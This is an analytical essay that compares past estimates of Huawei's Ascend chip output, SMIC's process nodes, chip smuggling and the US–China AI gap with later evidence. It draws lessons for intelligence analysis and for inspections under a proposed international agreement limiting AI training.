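Huawei had a stockpile of Ascend dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. More than 2.9 million of these dies, made in 2023 and 2024, ended up with Huawei in breach of American export rules. Epoch AI says Huawei bought them through a shell company, Sophgo, for roughly $500 million.

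The $500 million and 2.9 million figures are consistent. If TSMC charged about $10,000 for a 7nm wafer, as CSIS assumed, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Each wafer fits about 80 of the 910C's 665 mm² dies, so the order would contain about 4 million dies. For 2.9 million of them to work, TSMC would need a yield of about 72%, which is plausible for a process it had been running for years.

SemiAnalysis's figures for 2025 imply that Huawei needed this many dies:

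653,000 × 2 + 152,000 = 1,458,000

For 2024, SemiAnalysis estimates about 450,000 910Bs and a little over 50,000 910Cs, which adds roughly 560,000 dies and brings the two-year total to about 2 million. If one package in five failed in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million dies, still less than 2.9 million. On these figures, Huawei could have built every Ascend it shipped in 2024 and 2025 without any dies from SMIC.

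Huawei probably used some of SMIC's dies. Patel and colleagues say their shipment figures include dies from both manufacturers, and that the totals would have been "much lower" without the Taiwanese ones. They expected the stockpile to run out by about the middle of 2026.

A teardown supports part of this account. TechInsights announced in August 2025 that it had obtained a 910C and finished its first analyses, but at first it gave the results only to subscribers (TechInsights, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the findings public on 3 October. In multiple samples of the 910C, the logic dies came from TSMC and the memory, an older type of HBM, came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

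According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and selling those chips. This is consistent with Huawei still using an old stockpile a year later.

The teardown can't show what share of 910Cs contained TSMC dies, though several people wrote as if it could. Notebookcheck describes all 653,000 910Cs expected in 2025 as using TSMC dies. Even if half of them contained SMIC dies, three samples picked at random would all have TSMC dies one time in eight. Samples bought at about the same time may well also come from the same batch.

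McGuire has a better argument that the 910C was mostly made in Taiwan. Huawei's 2026 chips, the two versions of the Ascend 950, have less computing power than the 910C, which is odd for a company trying to catch up. McGuire thinks this could mean that TSMC made the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs, or even all of them. Epoch AI's explanation is that Huawei shrank its dies to improve yield once it depended on SMIC. This could be true even if SMIC had made some of the larger dies at high cost.

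Huawei may still be getting chips made abroad. Patel and colleagues believe that it uses other shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors made at TSMC, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity free for Ascends. In July 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained in a letter to Kessler that the rule requiring foundries to check who their customers are still had a loophole.

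### Whether Kessler was wrong

Epoch AI suggests the most charitable explanation, which is that the 200,000 may cover only chips produced entirely within China's supply chain. The statement would then be true but nearly meaningless, because CXMT, China's main memory maker, had hardly begun to produce HBM in 2025. The number of Ascends with both Chinese logic and Chinese HBM that year must have been close to zero.

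Kessler could instead have meant chips with dies from SMIC, whatever memory they used. In that case he may have been right, but nobody has published a reliable count. McGuire allows for few or none. Nvidia told the government that SMIC would have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, when it would be making 50,000 a month. If SMIC's output climbed steadily from nothing at the start of 2025 to that rate, it would have made only about 150,000 in 2025, and Nvidia's own numbers would support Kessler. SemiAnalysis disagrees strongly. It expected SMIC to produce enough in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would sit unfinished for lack of memory. (The same report elsewhere gives 1.175 million as the most Huawei could have made that year with unlimited memory, even counting TSMC's dies, so its estimate of SMIC's output is not very firm.)

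Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 chips seems too low to be called "capacity", however. Mizuho put the 910C's yield at around 30%, or 24 good dies from a wafer of 80. At two dies each, 200,000 910Cs would need fewer than 17,000 wafers a year, or about 1,400 a month. That is 3% of the 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated SMIC could make at 7nm and better by the end of 2025. SMIC might have chosen to give Ascends no more than that, since phone processors made better business sense and Huawei already had the Taiwanese dies. In that case, the ceiling reflected how SMIC chose to use its lines in 2025 rather than the most Ascends they could make.

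The context of the hearing also counts against Kessler. Huizenga and his colleagues wanted to know how many AI chips China would have, and Kessler treated 200,000 as Huawei's supply when he remarked on where those chips would go. He should have mentioned the nearly 3 million dies from Taiwan when Representative Ami Bera called the number surprisingly small. The department almost certainly knew about them. Two months earlier, Reuters had reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more from an American investigation, and the House committee on competition with China later cited that story in connection with these dies.

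So Kessler's statement was probably defensible as he worded it, at least if he meant SMIC's dies, but his figure was about four times too low as an answer to what Congress was asking. Officials who prepare such figures may prefer "capacity" because it measures how well the equipment controls are working, but the source of the dies doesn't matter to a Chinese company that wants to train a model.

### A figure that moved back a year

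McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* contains a smaller mistake. It cites SemiAnalysis as saying that Huawei would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips in 2025 because it was short of HBM. Patel and colleagues gave a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026. Their figure for 2025 was 805,000. McGuire most likely put the range in the wrong year, since he describes the same shortage and the same 1.5 million units that lacked memory, though he could have had another SemiAnalysis publication in mind. He also calls the 1.5 million units "dies", but SemiAnalysis was counting chips, most of which would need two dies each.

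Because of the slip, the highest detailed estimate of 2025 seemed to support the lowest. The slip may also explain why McGuire called 800,000 chips double the highest public estimates. The Wall Street Journal had published that figure by early June, and SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher one in September. Even if he meant only 910Cs, SemiAnalysis's estimate of 653,000 was well above the 400,000 he took as the top of the range.

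It did little to weaken his argument that Huawei was nowhere near Nvidia, because he had tested the argument under two assumptions. Huawei produced about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 under the "aggressive" assumption of 800,000 910Cs, and less than 3% under the median assumption. The aggressive assumption, which he considered extreme, turned out to be nearly right on units but somewhat high on computing power, because about a quarter of Huawei's chips were the weaker 910Bs by Epoch AI's count.

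### What Nvidia told the government

Nvidia's figure of 1 million chips for 2025 was closer than Kessler's. It was about 23% above IDC's later count, a modest error for this subject. But Nvidia drew a much worse conclusion from its figure than Kessler did. It told the government that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", and that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia stayed shut out of China. It gave no timeframe and did not mention that Huawei's chips are weaker.

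The claim fails because Huawei's million chips a year could not replace American output. Nvidia's chief executive had said the company would make four to five million chips in 2025, each far more powerful than an Ascend. Lennart Heim, a chip policy researcher, told The Wire China that the United States would produce the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs in 2025 and 2026 combined.

The report also cited Huawei's stockpile of 2 to 3 million AI chips made by TSMC as a sign of strength. These were dies, and each 910C uses two, so they would make at most 1.5 million 910Cs. Heim thought the stockpile was a sign of weakness, because Huawei would have had little reason to use TSMC if China could make that many itself.

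Nvidia wanted permission to sell to China, and a powerful Huawei strengthened its case. An Nvidia spokesperson declined to comment on the report but said that leading Chinese models optimised for domestic hardware proved that China could build competitive AI systems. Those models are fair evidence that Ascend chips work, but they don't show how many there are.

### The memory shortage that Huawei designed around

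In its boldest forecast, SemiAnalysis expected that in 2026 SMIC would have plenty of capacity for logic dies and that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei's output instead. China had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, of which Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million. About 7 million arrived between 2 December 2024, when the US announced controls on HBM, and 31 December, when companies had to comply. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. SemiAnalysis expected it to run out around the end of 2025.

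After that Huawei would have to rely on CXMT, which they thought would make about 2 million stacks in 2026:

2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 910Cs

They calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million Ascends with unlimited memory. They concluded that without smuggling it would make fewer in 2026 than in 2025, and could not reach even 1 million unless it got more foreign HBM.

Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The table below shows how it reaches that total. The last column applies its conversion method to each row.

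| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | About 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | About 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

SemiAnalysis's forecast for Chinese HBM was about right. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to supply 240,000 chips, slightly below SemiAnalysis's range. Epoch AI also expects fewer stacks than SemiAnalysis predicted, because the 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory needs only four. CXMT is expanding from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, but a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so most of the added HBM won't be in chips until 2027.

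SemiAnalysis missed the 950PR. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode, and has to read through its parameters again for each token. Decode therefore needs very fast memory, while prefill can use slower memory. Huawei put the same logic dies into both versions of the 950, but gave the prefill version, the 950PR, a slower kind of memory that CXMT could already make in bulk. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the 910C's.

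Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Ten days after they published, Huawei announced a roadmap that included the 950PR. Their objection still has some force, because a data centre full of 950PRs can process prompts quickly but needs other chips, which require HBM, to generate the answers well.

For Ascends that use HBM, SemiAnalysis's forecast holds up well. Epoch AI's figures add up to 750,000 of them in 2026, compared with 800,000 Ascends in 2025, and their combined computing power falls slightly, from about 530,000 H100e to 500,000. All of the expected growth comes from a chip without HBM that SemiAnalysis did not foresee. This is a common error in bottleneck forecasts, where the analyst measures the scarce part correctly but assumes that the customer will keep using it in the same way.

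### How firm the 1.5 million is

Epoch AI's total is a forecast, and nobody has published a count for 2026. Half of that total, 750,000 950PR chips, comes from a news report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that figure also comes from Huawei, so the match is weak confirmation.

The 430,000 910Cs depend on what remained of the HBM stockpile. On Epoch AI's figures Huawei had used about 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025, so small changes to the assumption that it got 80% of the stockpile have a large effect on the remainder:

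| Huawei's share of the stockpile | Stacks left for 2026 | 910Cs they would supply |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| 80% | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| 90% | 4.1 million | 410,000 |

Smuggled memory accounts for another 150,000 910Cs and for the 80,000 950DTs in the last row of the earlier table. SemiAnalysis had alleged that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, were sending non-functional chips to China with HBM attached. Epoch AI treated the two companies' monthly revenue above its usual level as payment for smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte, and assumed that Huawei received 80% of the memory. It calls the result a scenario. Without smuggling, the total for 2026 would be about 1.27 million chips.

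Epoch AI's model also estimates production from the memory supply and assumes there are enough logic dies, which may be wrong for the 910C. If Huawei had used about 2.5 million of its Taiwanese dies by the end of 2025, it had perhaps 400,000 left, enough for around 150,000 more 910Cs after failures in assembly. SMIC would need to have made the large dies for the other 280,000, which is possible if SemiAnalysis is right about SMIC but very unlikely if McGuire is right.

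At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Companies do not normally admit to shortages to impress customers, so the admission suggests that parts are still scarce, but Huawei could be short of chips whether it makes 1 million or 2 million.

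### Why a fourfold error changed so little

For all the argument over units, Huawei's share of the world's computing power is small on any of these estimates. In 2026 it makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, 1.5 million against 5.9 million. The average Ascend counts for 0.59 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip for 3.9, because most of Nvidia's output is now from its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations. Multiplying the two ratios gives

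(1.5 ÷ 5.9) × (0.59 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 3.8%

which is the same as 880,000 H100e out of 23 million. At the far end of Epoch AI's uncertainty the share is 6%. If Huawei somehow made four times as many chips as Epoch AI expects, it would reach 15%.

For 2025, too, both estimates lead to the conclusion that Huawei could not rival Nvidia worldwide. McGuire's 800,000 910Cs came to 5.3% of Nvidia's computing power, so Kessler's 200,000 would have come to about 1.3%. The gap is probably wider in practice. On paper a 910C has about 80% of an H100's computing power, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60% as well.

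Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters more than computing power for some work. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, while its computing power stays around 1% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also considered an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. That would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power.

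For some decisions, though, the fourfold error did matter. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), the House committee on competition with China, used Kessler's 200,000 in a letter to Lutnick opposing sales of Nvidia's H20. It argued that Chinese companies couldn't make enough chips to replace the H20s, so a ban would not simply send buyers to Huawei. Here the right comparison is with Nvidia's sales in China. Analysts thought Nvidia had sold about 1 million H20s in 2024, and an H20 has roughly 15% of an H100's computing power:

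| | H100e |
|---|---|
| 1 million H20s | About 150,000 |
| 200,000 910Cs | About 160,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 output, according to Epoch AI | 530,000 |

Huawei's entire output was more than three times as large as a year of H20 sales, but on Kessler's figure it would barely have matched them. The H20 is worth more than this comparison implies because it has plenty of fast memory and mature software. Chinese companies also wanted every chip they could get from either supplier. The committee may still have been right to oppose the sales, but the number it relied on greatly understated Huawei's ability to replace the H20.

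Five months later, in December 2025, President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. The decision reportedly took into account much higher estimates, which held that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, quoted that report in a second letter to Lutnick and asked for the analysis behind the estimates (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The two official figures don't strictly contradict each other, since they refer to different years, but Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make only 430,000 910Cs in 2026 and 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds.

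Even 3 million 910Cs would have had only about a tenth of the computing power that Nvidia ships in 2026. According to the same report, officials had been impressed instead by Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that performed as well as Nvidia's best. It links 384 chips, while Nvidia's links 72. Comparing single systems therefore makes Huawei look strong but hides how much its shortage of chips limits the number of systems it can build. McGuire calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in a single year would give it more computing power than it could otherwise make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

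## What the six cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares claims from all six cases with the best later evidence. "Too low" means that the claimant underestimated what China turned out to have or do, and "too high" means that the claimant overestimated it.

| Case | Who and when | Claim | Best later evidence | Error | Strength of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
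| SMIC's 7nm chips | Shilov, 2020 | Volume production in 2021 or 2022 | Miner chip, reportedly mass-produced from July 2021 | About right | Fair |
| | Hutcheson, before mid-2022 | 7nm not commercially feasible for SMIC | Teardowns in 2022 and 2023 | Too low | Strong |
| | Kendler and Estevez, Commerce, Dec 2023 to March 2024 | Poor yields would hold back 7nm output | Nearly 49 million Huawei phones sold in 2024 | Too low, by an unknown amount | Fair |
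| 5nm and EUV | Financial Times, Feb 2024 | 5nm phone chips as early as 2024 | Teardowns in 2024 and 2025 | Too high, by at least a year | Strong |
| | Bloomberg, Nov 2024 | Huawei stuck at 7nm until at least 2026 | N+3 chip, Dec 2025 | About right | Strong |
| | Fouquet, ASML, April 2025 | Chinese EUV machine "many, many years" off | Reports of a prototype | Still open | Weak |
| AI models | Raimondo, Dec 2023 | US ahead by a couple of years | Chinese model passed GPT-4 five months later | Too low, by up to 19 months | Fair |
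| | Amodei, Jan 2025 | DeepSeek V3 seven to ten months behind | Average gap of seven months | About right | Fair |
| | Fedasiuk, July 2026 | Gap close to "a matter of weeks" | Four to five months on Epoch AI's index | Too high, by about three months | Weak: another index gives under two months |
| DeepSeek | Popular reading, Jan 2025 | V3 cost a fiftieth of its rivals | A final run costing an eleventh of Llama's | Too high, 4.5-fold | Fair |
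| | Wang, Jan 2025 | About 50,000 H100s | SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000 | Too high, perhaps fivefold | Weak |
| Smuggling | CNAS, 2023 | Even odds of more than 12,500 chips in 2024 | Later median of 140,000 | Too low, elevenfold | Weak |
| | Huang, May 2025 | No evidence of diversion | Criminal charges and his reported admission | Too low, by an unknown amount | Strong on existence, weak on size |
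| Ascend chips | Kessler, June 2025 | Capacity of 200,000 at most in 2025 | 812,000 shipped | Too low, fourfold, unless he meant SMIC's dies alone | Fair |
| | Nvidia, 2025 | 1 million sold in 2025 | 812,000 shipped | Too high, by 23% | Fair |
| | SemiAnalysis, Sept 2025 | Fewer in 2026 than in 2025 | Forecast of 1.5 million for 2026 | Too low, by almost half | Weak |

### Existence, cost and scale

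Several of these errors began when someone used evidence about one question to answer another. Hutcheson knew that SMIC was developing a 7nm process but doubted that it could be profitable, so the chip surprised him. Kendler and Estevez knew that yields were poor and concluded that output would be small. People made the opposite mistake with 5nm. SMIC seems to have had a process on a pilot line, and they wrote as if Huawei could soon sell phones with 5nm chips. People could easily make the same mistake with reports of a Chinese EUV prototype.

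Confusing whether China can make a chip with what the chip costs or how many it can make can therefore lead to estimates that are too high or too low. This confusion doesn't explain the errors about AI models, because copying a trained model costs almost nothing.

Using one term for different things affected even more of the claims. "5nm" can be a label or a transistor density, DeepSeek's "cost" can be one training run or a whole research programme, and Kessler's "capacity" was not the same as IDC's shipments. Some apparent errors shrink or disappear once the definitions match, and Kessler's may be one of them. The smuggling forecast is different, because CNAS's forecast for 2024 and its later estimate both count controlled chips that reached China. The elevenfold difference between them therefore reflects a real change in CNAS's judgement.

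### Stockpiles and substitutes

Analysts who leave out what China already has, or can still get from abroad, tend to produce estimates that are too low. Kessler's figure left out the Taiwanese dies, and people who dismissed SMIC's 7nm plans gave too little weight to the foreign machines it had and could still buy. A new control can also enlarge a stockpile, as happened when buyers rushed to get HBM in December 2024.

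The 5nm forecast of February 2024 is the exception. The Financial Times's sources took full account of the American and Dutch machines SMIC owned and were still too optimistic.

A related mistake is to assume that a scarce part has no substitute. The shortages were real, but SMIC used multiple patterning instead of EUV, DeepSeek used H800s instead of H100s, and Huawei used slower memory instead of HBM.

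At 5nm, however, the lack of EUV has held SMIC back much more. Using the same substitute as before, it had not matched TSMC's 5nm by the end of 2025. Substitutes reduce yield or speed or raise costs, and here these drawbacks grew with each smaller node. SMIC's ability to make 7nm chips without EUV was therefore a poor basis for predicting when it would reach 5nm.

### One success, and a policy to defend

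Analysts made some of the clearest overestimates by extrapolating from a single success. Hutcheson projected six years of progress from one laptop, which turned out to contain a 7nm chip. Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" estimate followed the release of one strong model, whose developer had chosen which benchmarks to publish. The smuggling forecast is again an exception, because CNAS expected growth and its forecast was still too low.

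The last possible explanation is that the policies people favoured shaped their numbers. *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, describes two ways this can happen inside a government. Officials can bully analysts into giving the answer they want, which it calls direct politicisation, or signal which answer they would like and reward people who supply it, which it calls indirect politicisation.

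There is no public evidence of bullying in any of the six cases, but indirect pressure is harder to rule out. Within a six-month period in 2025, the US government relied on two conflicting figures for Huawei's output. It used one that was probably much too low when Commerce officials were defending the export controls, and one that was probably much too high when President Trump let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Each figure supported the government's policy at the time, but outsiders don't know how anyone arrived at either.

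In the 7nm case, Hutcheson was badly wrong even though he had no policy to defend. People with an interest can also be right. Amodei gave one of the best estimates of DeepSeek's lag while he was campaigning for tighter controls. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, yet its count of Ascends was much more accurate than Kessler's, although it wrongly concluded that Huawei could supply the world. Gregory Allen, a chip expert who supports the controls, told The Wire China that such statements had "really damaged their credibility on Capitol Hill". If he is right, Congress may now also discount the parts of Nvidia's evidence that were sound.

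### Whether the errors lean one way

The record on chips and AI is mixed, although many people in Washington think American assessments habitually underestimate the country's adversaries. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) opens with the claim that those adversaries are counting on being underestimated, and gives cyberattacks and China's strategy towards Taiwan as examples.

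Of the 12 misses in the table, seven were too low and five too high. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about three-quarters of the time:

1 − 924 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 77%

Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 coin tosses, 924 have exactly six heads. The comparison with coin tosses is only a rough check, because the 12 claims are neither a random sample nor independent.

People mostly revisit a claim when it has embarrassed someone, which makes misses seem more common than they are. The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that someone who studies only failures can't tell whether the supposed causes were also present in the successes. In the two failures he studies, American intelligence agencies erred in opposite directions, underestimating the danger to the Shah of Iran in 1978 and overestimating Iraq's weapons programmes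 in 2002.

Successes get much less attention. Jervis (2017) wrote in *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of the British inquiry into the Iraq war, that they "appear self-validating". He argued that if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been too certain. The Mate 60 Pro is famous, but hardly anyone mentions that Bloomberg correctly expected Huawei to stay at 7nm through 2025. People also rarely ask whether an accurate figure rested on good work. Nvidia's count of Ascends was fairly close, but the company had taken it from other analysts.

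The errors about SMIC also changed direction. Sceptics underestimated the company before the Mate 60 Pro, but several prominent forecasts made afterwards were too high. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts 1978) describes how a mistake can distort the next judgement. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, wrongly expected an attack in May 1973. When he correctly expected one in October, he had lost too much credibility to persuade his colleagues. Sceptics of SMIC similarly lost credibility over 7nm shortly before they were right about 5nm.

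Officials of the Commerce Department, which runs the controls, lean more clearly toward the low side. They made three of the seven low claims in the table and none of the high ones.

Calling an estimate "too high" or "too low" can also hide what the error implies about Chinese ability. Anyone who believed Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s would have overestimated DeepSeek's hardware and given its engineers too little credit. American officials who call distillation the main reason for Chinese progress may also be giving Chinese engineers too little credit.

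### Who was right about what

Teardown laboratories did best at identifying what a chip was and who made it. No later evidence has overturned TechInsights' identification of SMIC's chips in the miner, the phones or the laptop. But Hutcheson, the firm's vice chair, was wrong about both 7nm and the laptop when he made forecasts before the laboratory had examined a sample.

SemiAnalysis, the most detailed market analysis, estimated current production well. Its figure of 805,000 Ascends for 2025 is within 1% of IDC's count, although IDC may have included weaker products. Its forecast for 2026, when Huawei changed the design of its chips, was less accurate. Think tanks explained causes better than they estimated quantities. CNAS understood why smuggling would grow, but its estimates were far too low.

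AI models are the easiest to assess because outsiders can run them. When Amodei estimated DeepSeek's lag, he was judging a model his company could download, but ASML can't examine the prototype in Shenzhen, and Nvidia can't count wafers at SMIC. Rival companies know their own sales and can test a competitor's product, but their other claims about China deserve no special trust.

Commerce officials did worst on quantities, at least in public. They may have had better figures in private.

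### The Annual Threat Assessments

Congress requires the intelligence agencies to report each year on threats to the United States, and they publish an unclassified version. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released the *2023 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* less than six months before the Mate 60 Pro came out. The agencies wrote that, because of export controls, China was focusing on "lower-capability, commodity chip technology", and they expected most of its new factories to make older kinds of chips. Andrew Erickson, a scholar of China's military, reprinted the assessment's China text as *ODNI's "Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community"* (2023).

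That may have been a fair description of the factories, but it was a poor guide to what SMIC was doing. China was expanding production of older chips while developing more advanced ones. The agencies used information available up to 18 January 2023, six months after TechInsights reported the 7nm miner chip, but the China text doesn't mention 7nm.

A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) wrote that China was making progress on 7nm chips "for cryptocurrency mining and cellular devices". It expected China to have trouble with "high-quality, high-volume production of cutting-edge chips" without EUV. The assessment included the mining chip about 18 months after TechInsights found it, and only after the phone had made headlines.

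This forecast has held up if "cutting-edge" means 5nm or better. If the term includes 7nm, Huawei's phone sales in 2024 are evidence against the forecast's claim about volume, though perhaps not its claim about quality. The passage also leaves out AI chips, although Huawei shipped them in large numbers that year.

The agencies have published little about AI that outsiders can check. The 2025 edition gave no estimate of the gap. In its next edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" and repeated that it aims to lead the world by 2030. That ranking is right, but by then it was an easy judgment. The sections on AI and on China's overall strategy do not mention SMIC's process node or Huawei's output.

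The same document contains much bolder judgements on other subjects. The agencies expect the number of missiles that threaten the American homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. So they are willing to publish figures and dates. They may have had no estimate of Chinese chip output that they trusted, or they may have had one and kept it classified. They may also have wanted to stay out of the argument over Nvidia's exports, where any number they published would have been quoted.

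### Missing facts and wrong assumptions

An estimate can fail because the analyst lacked a fact or misunderstood the facts at hand. Heuer explores this difference in *Do You Really Need More Information?*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts. He separates data-driven analysis, where people agree on the method and mainly need accurate data, from conceptually driven analysis, where the answer depends at least as much on the analyst's assumptions as on the data.

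People disagreed about the chip in the 2025 laptop because they lacked data, and TechInsights settled the question within a few weeks by examining one. More facts would not have helped Hutcheson in the same way before 2022, because he judged SMIC as an ordinary business and didn't allow for a customer as desperate as Huawei.

Heuer also distinguishes between knowing the value of an important variable and knowing which variables are important. SemiAnalysis measured China's supply of HBM well but assumed that Huawei would keep needing it in every chip. CNAS recognized that smuggling was important but misjudged its scale.

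More information can also make people too confident. Heuer's chapter describes an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers each chose the most useful items from a list of 88 facts about a horse's record. They then predicted the results of 40 races using 5, 10, 20 and 40 of these items. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but their confidence rose at every step.

The smuggling estimates may carry a similar risk. The top of CNAS's range for 2024 was 40 times the bottom, while the top of Epoch AI's later range for the cumulative total was less than six times the bottom. Some of the narrowing is justified because Epoch AI had better evidence, including the Supermicro indictment. But nobody had measured the detection rate in the meantime, and we won't learn it from more stories about individual brokers.

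Betts put more of the blame on the people who receive intelligence, arguing that major failures come mainly from leaders' psychology and that leaders often dismiss correct estimates. The 7nm case fits this fairly well, since the Commerce Department knew of TechInsights' finding more than a year before the Mate 60 Pro. Kessler's department almost certainly knew about the Taiwanese dies too. The explanation doesn't fit smuggling in 2023, because officials had no good public estimate to dismiss.

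Jervis also criticised analysts for failing to ask what evidence they should expect to see if they were right. PhoneArena did ask this about SMIC's 5nm process, and the answer was clear from the Mate 70. Raimondo's lack of evidence for production "at scale" was much less informative, because the Mate 60 Pro had been on sale for only three weeks. Huang's statement that there was no evidence of smuggling was even less informative, because Nvidia had reasons not to look for any.

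Better analysis does not always produce a different answer. Jervis thought that in the Iranian and Iraqi cases it would mostly have made the agencies less certain. The same is probably true of the 2023 threat assessment. From the evidence public that January, a careful analyst could have written that SMIC had made at least one kind of 7nm chip, and that outsiders did not know how many it could make or whether it could make one for a phone. Such an assessment would have made the Mate 60 Pro less of a shock, though it would not have predicted the phone.

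Missing facts may become the bigger problem for chips. *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, published in American Affairs in late 2024, reports that China's semiconductor association warned insiders in May 2024 not to give technical information to the media or outside consultants. The article compares this to supercomputing, where Chinese institutions largely stopped announcing new machines after the United States imposed controls in 2015. SMIC's early publicity for N+1 would be less likely today. The article also predicted that continued American pressure would eventually drive China's AI developers into secrecy, but in July 2026 Moonshot was still releasing its best model for anyone to download.

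## What the record means for intelligence tips to international inspectors

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, and an American agency later learned that China was breaking the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that covers this case. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A new technical body would receive intelligence from member states, and an Executive Council could order a challenge inspection based on credible information. The accused country would have 24 hours to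 let the inspectors in.

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign this agreement. But the parties to any agreement that limits chips or training would have to decide how much weight to give a tip, and the six cases suggest that this depends mostly on the claim it contains.

### Totals and checkable claims

Inspectors might receive a tip that China holds a million undeclared H100e. They can't check a national total by visiting a site, so they would have to judge the method used to estimate it. In the cases above, figures of this kind were off by a factor of four or five, and one forecast differed from its makers' later estimate by a factor of 11. A tip about a building or a shipment is much easier to test.

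| What the tip claims | How inspectors could check it | What it means if they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A national stock of undeclared chips | Audit sales and production records over months | Very little |
| A building with 10,000 undeclared chips | Enter it and count them | The chips are not there that day |
| A shipment diverted from its declared buyer | Look for the servers at the buyer's site | The servers are there, if they are genuine |
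| A chip with a known serial number in a particular hall | Read the number | The tip was wrong, or someone moved the chip |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the quality of a tip matters. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a certain building hides a data centre. An agency then names the building, and the inspectors believe it would do so 70% of the time if the data centre exists and 7% of the time if it doesn't. The tip multiplies the odds of a data centre by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9, which raises the chance to 53%. If the agency would name a building with no data centre 35% of the time, the tip would only double the odds, and the chance would rise to 18%.

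Even an 18% chance that a tip is right is enough to justify inspecting a building, though it would be a poor basis for sanctions. The draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If inspectors used them all on the weaker kind of tip, they would find three or four hidden data centres, compared with ten or 11 for the better kind. They would also learn how often each agency was right, which nobody can learn from estimates of national totals because there is never an exact count to check them against.

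*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence in steps. They could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious organisation or site more closely, and in an extreme case demand that the country switch off some or all of its AI clusters while they investigate. A disputed national total seems enough to justify asking for clarification, but a total with an error range as wide as those in this record shouldn't lead to a shutdown.

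### What a declaration could hide

Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, makes a good worked example. Suppose China declared 290,000 H100e of smuggled chips. That would agree with the bottom of the range, but the declaration could still leave out as much as

1,600,000 − 290,000 = 1.31 million H100e

That is enough for 131 sites of 10,000 H100e each. By Scher and colleagues' figures, one such site could reach the treaty's limit in about 28 hours. Even a far better estimate would leave room for a serious breach. If analysts knew the total was 660,000 H100e, give or take 5%, they could still be off by 33,000 in either direction, enough for three such sites.

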